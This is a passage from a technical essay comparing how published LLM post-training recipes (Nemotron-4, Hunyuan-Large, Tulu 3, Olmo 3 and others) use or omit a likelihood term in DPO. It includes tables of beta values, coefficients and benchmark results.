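In the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA reports that the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses both dropped consistently during DPO while the gap between them grew, even when the chosen responses were good. The model also tended to overfit when training ran long enough, and a gain on one benchmark, such as MT-Bench, usually came with a loss on another, such as the knowledge test MMLU. NVIDIA added a weighted SFT loss on the chosen responses to reduce these problems.

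NVIDIA describes likelihood displacement, but its explanation of why the added loss helps is closer to pessimism. It says the loss keeps the model from moving far from the preference data, which matters especially because the reference model did not write those data. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that the term ties the model to responses that the data cover. NVIDIA draws on both explanations but did not test either.

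The term also makes the model imitate the chosen responses, including poor ones. For prompts without a known answer, NVIDIA therefore used a reward model to select pairs with a good chosen response, which left 160,000 examples. It then trained the model further with its own Reward-aware Preference Optimization, using 300,000 examples with looser filtering and a likelihood coefficient of 0.00001, the lowest value in the range NVIDIA had searched for DPO. A smaller coefficient makes sense when the chosen responses are worse. It also suits this loss, which gives the implicit reward gap a finite target and so puts less pressure on the model to keep lowering the probability of the rejected response.

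NVIDIA searched unusually small values of $\beta$ for DPO, from 0.0003 to 0.003. If the loss sums log-probabilities over tokens, a gap of 100 between the two log-ratios changes the sigmoid's argument by at most 0.3, so the sigmoid factor $s$ stays above 0.42. The weight on each pair's gradient then hardly falls during training, and the KL penalty does little to keep the model near its reference. The learning rate, the length of training and the likelihood term are then the main limits on how far the model drifts.

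*Hunyuan-Large* (Tencent, 2024) describes a DPO stage that combines a fixed preference dataset with new responses from the current model, from which a reward model picks the best and the worst. Tencent adds an SFT loss on the chosen response and gives much the same reason as Meta, that it stabilizes training by preventing a fall in the chosen log-probability. It cites the Llama 3 and Nemotron-4 reports for the approach, so the agreement among the three companies is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. Tencent also keeps the sign of the SFT term positive on newly collected responses, where Mei and colleagues' theory would reverse it, but without a comparison this doesn't show which sign works better.

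### Recipes that leave the term out

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes unusually detailed training recipes, and its recent ones do not use the likelihood term. For *Tulu 3* (2024), it chose length-normalized DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length before comparing the two. Ai2's stated aim was to reduce the bias of human and model judges towards long answers.

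Ai2 chose the loss by training an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback and averaging the results over a set of benchmarks. The checkpoint averaged 55.7 before this training.

| Loss | $\beta$ | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 53.4 |
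| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 | 57.3 |

Ai2 also tried SimPO, which needs no reference model, and PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Neither beat the starting checkpoint. Ai2 did not include DPO+NLL in the comparison, so the results don't show that length normalization works better than the likelihood term.

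Ai2's results don't clearly show that length-normalized DPO beats plain DPO either. The two length-normalized runs that improved on the checkpoint were the ones trained least, either at a fifth of the learning rate or for one epoch instead of three. Ai2 ran plain DPO only for three epochs at the higher rate. In the other length-normalized runs, the score rose with $\beta$ until it equalled the checkpoint's, as expected if the penalty mostly limited the damage from training.

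Even so, length normalization can act as a partial substitute for the likelihood term. It divides the upward push by the chosen response's length and the downward push by the rejected response's length. Let $\bar g_w$ and $\bar g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' average log-probability per token. By the gradient condition, the chosen response then loses probability when

$$\langle\bar g_w,\bar g_l\rangle>\|\bar g_w\|^2$$

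This is the condition for plain DPO with averages instead of sums. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 150, their average per-token gradients have equal norms, and the cosine between those gradients is 0.8. Under plain DPO, $\kappa$ is $0.8\times1.5=1.2$, so the chosen response loses probability. With length normalization, the corresponding ratio is 0.8, so the chosen response gains probability. Normalization thus prevents displacement caused by a longer rejected response, but not displacement caused by a less predictable rejected response.

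Ai2 kept this loss, with $\beta=5$ and no likelihood term, for the models in *Olmo 3* (2025). To train the versions that reason at length before answering, it took chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, relying on the difference in quality between the two. It found that further SFT on Qwen3 32B's reasoning "outright hurts" its model, and concluded that the model had little left to learn by imitation.

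This finding gives a reason to leave out the likelihood term, because that term applies the same kind of training at a lower weight. DPO on these pairs still improved the 7-billion-parameter model on several hard tests. Its accuracy rose from 57.6% to 62.7% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 67.8% to 75.1% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Its accuracy fell from 94.4% to 92.4% on the easier MATH problems and from 77.9% to 75.9% on IFEval. These figures are means of three runs.

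The gains on hard problems show that DPO can improve reasoning without the log-likelihood term, although plain DPO did not improve MATH accuracy in Pang and colleagues' experiments. Ai2 started from a far stronger model, used a learning rate of only $8\times10^{-8}$, and tuned the amount of data because too much preference training made the model worse. The drops on MATH and IFEval could be the kind of damage the term is meant to prevent. Ai2 had less need to prevent such damage because it followed DPO with reinforcement learning, partly on tasks with checkable answers. The finished model scored 95.1% on MATH and 88.2% on IFEval.

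Other researchers have adopted Ai2's settings. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trains SFT checkpoints from several developers with length-normalized DPO, and uses $\beta=5$ for seven of its eight models. The researchers chose this loss, so it doesn't show how the developers trained those models. The paper also calls the DPO objective inherently length-normalized, whereas *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the standard version as a sum over tokens and treats the normalized one as the OLMo setting. Readers therefore have to check which version of DPO each paper means before comparing their $\beta$ values.

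Performance can also collapse without the likelihood term when training starts from an Olmo 3 checkpoint. Leng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter instruction-following version with a loss on groups of eight responses. Without the term and with $\beta$ set to 2, the model's average on six mathematics benchmarks was 38.2% at step 200 and zero at the end of training. With a coefficient of 1 on the term and the same $\beta$, the average was 50.6% at step 500 and 46.5% at the end. With the same coefficient and $\beta$ raised to 10, the final average was 50.4%.

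The run that collapsed used $\beta=2$, which also did worst in Ai2's tests on a different model. A larger $\beta$, a shorter run and a likelihood term may be partly interchangeable ways to keep the model from changing too much. That would explain why Ai2 can do without the term while Leng and colleagues find it critical.

### Published coefficients as relative weights

Researchers still use the term with smaller models. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) applies length-normalized DPO with $\beta=0.5$ and a likelihood coefficient of 0.5 to Qwen3.5-4B, to keep the chosen responses likely during preference training. After training, the per-token probability of the chosen responses was still close to the reference model's, while that of the rejected responses had fallen by a factor of about 1.2 million. The result matches the term's purpose, but the researchers' explanation again does not rest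 on a comparison with training without the term.

The table shows the published coefficients as relative weights at the start of training, when $s=0.5$, assuming a chosen response of 100 tokens. If it is unclear whether a recipe averages or sums the likelihood over tokens, the table gives both values.

| Recipe | Coefficient | $\beta$ | Weight if averaged | Weight if summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
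| Pang and colleagues, school mathematics | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | – |
| Llama 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 4 |
| *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, DPO search ranges | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.00007 to 0.07 | 0.007 to 6.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, chat | $0.005\beta$ | cancels | – | 0.01 |
| *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* | 0.03 | 0.1 (assumed) | 0.006 | 0.6 |
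| Leng and colleagues | 1 | 2 to 15 | 0.13 to 1 | – |
| *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | – |
| *Tulu 3* and *Olmo 3* | none | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss in the last three rows is also length-normalized, so the length cancels. The value for Liu and colleagues comes from their formula, though their code may have used a stronger term.

NVIDIA most likely summed the log-likelihood over tokens. If it had averaged instead, the strongest setting in its search would have added only 7% to the push on the chosen response, and the weakest would have had almost no effect. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* tested five weights between 0.01 and 0.5, most likely on an averaged log-likelihood, and 0.03 did best on AlpacaEval 2.0, so on chat data a weak term did better than a strong one.

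The weight for Llama 3 is probably also small, which makes Meta's explanation harder to accept as it stands. At Meta's average length of 284 tokens, a length-normalized term reaches the threshold of 0.4 for a pair with $\kappa=1.4$ only when $s$ has fallen to about 0.018. By then the implicit reward already gives the annotator's choice a probability of 98%, so the term, like Liu and colleagues', could hardly prevent an early fall on such pairs. If Meta summed the log-likelihood instead, the term would be strong enough from the start, but it would also outweigh the preference signal on most pairs.
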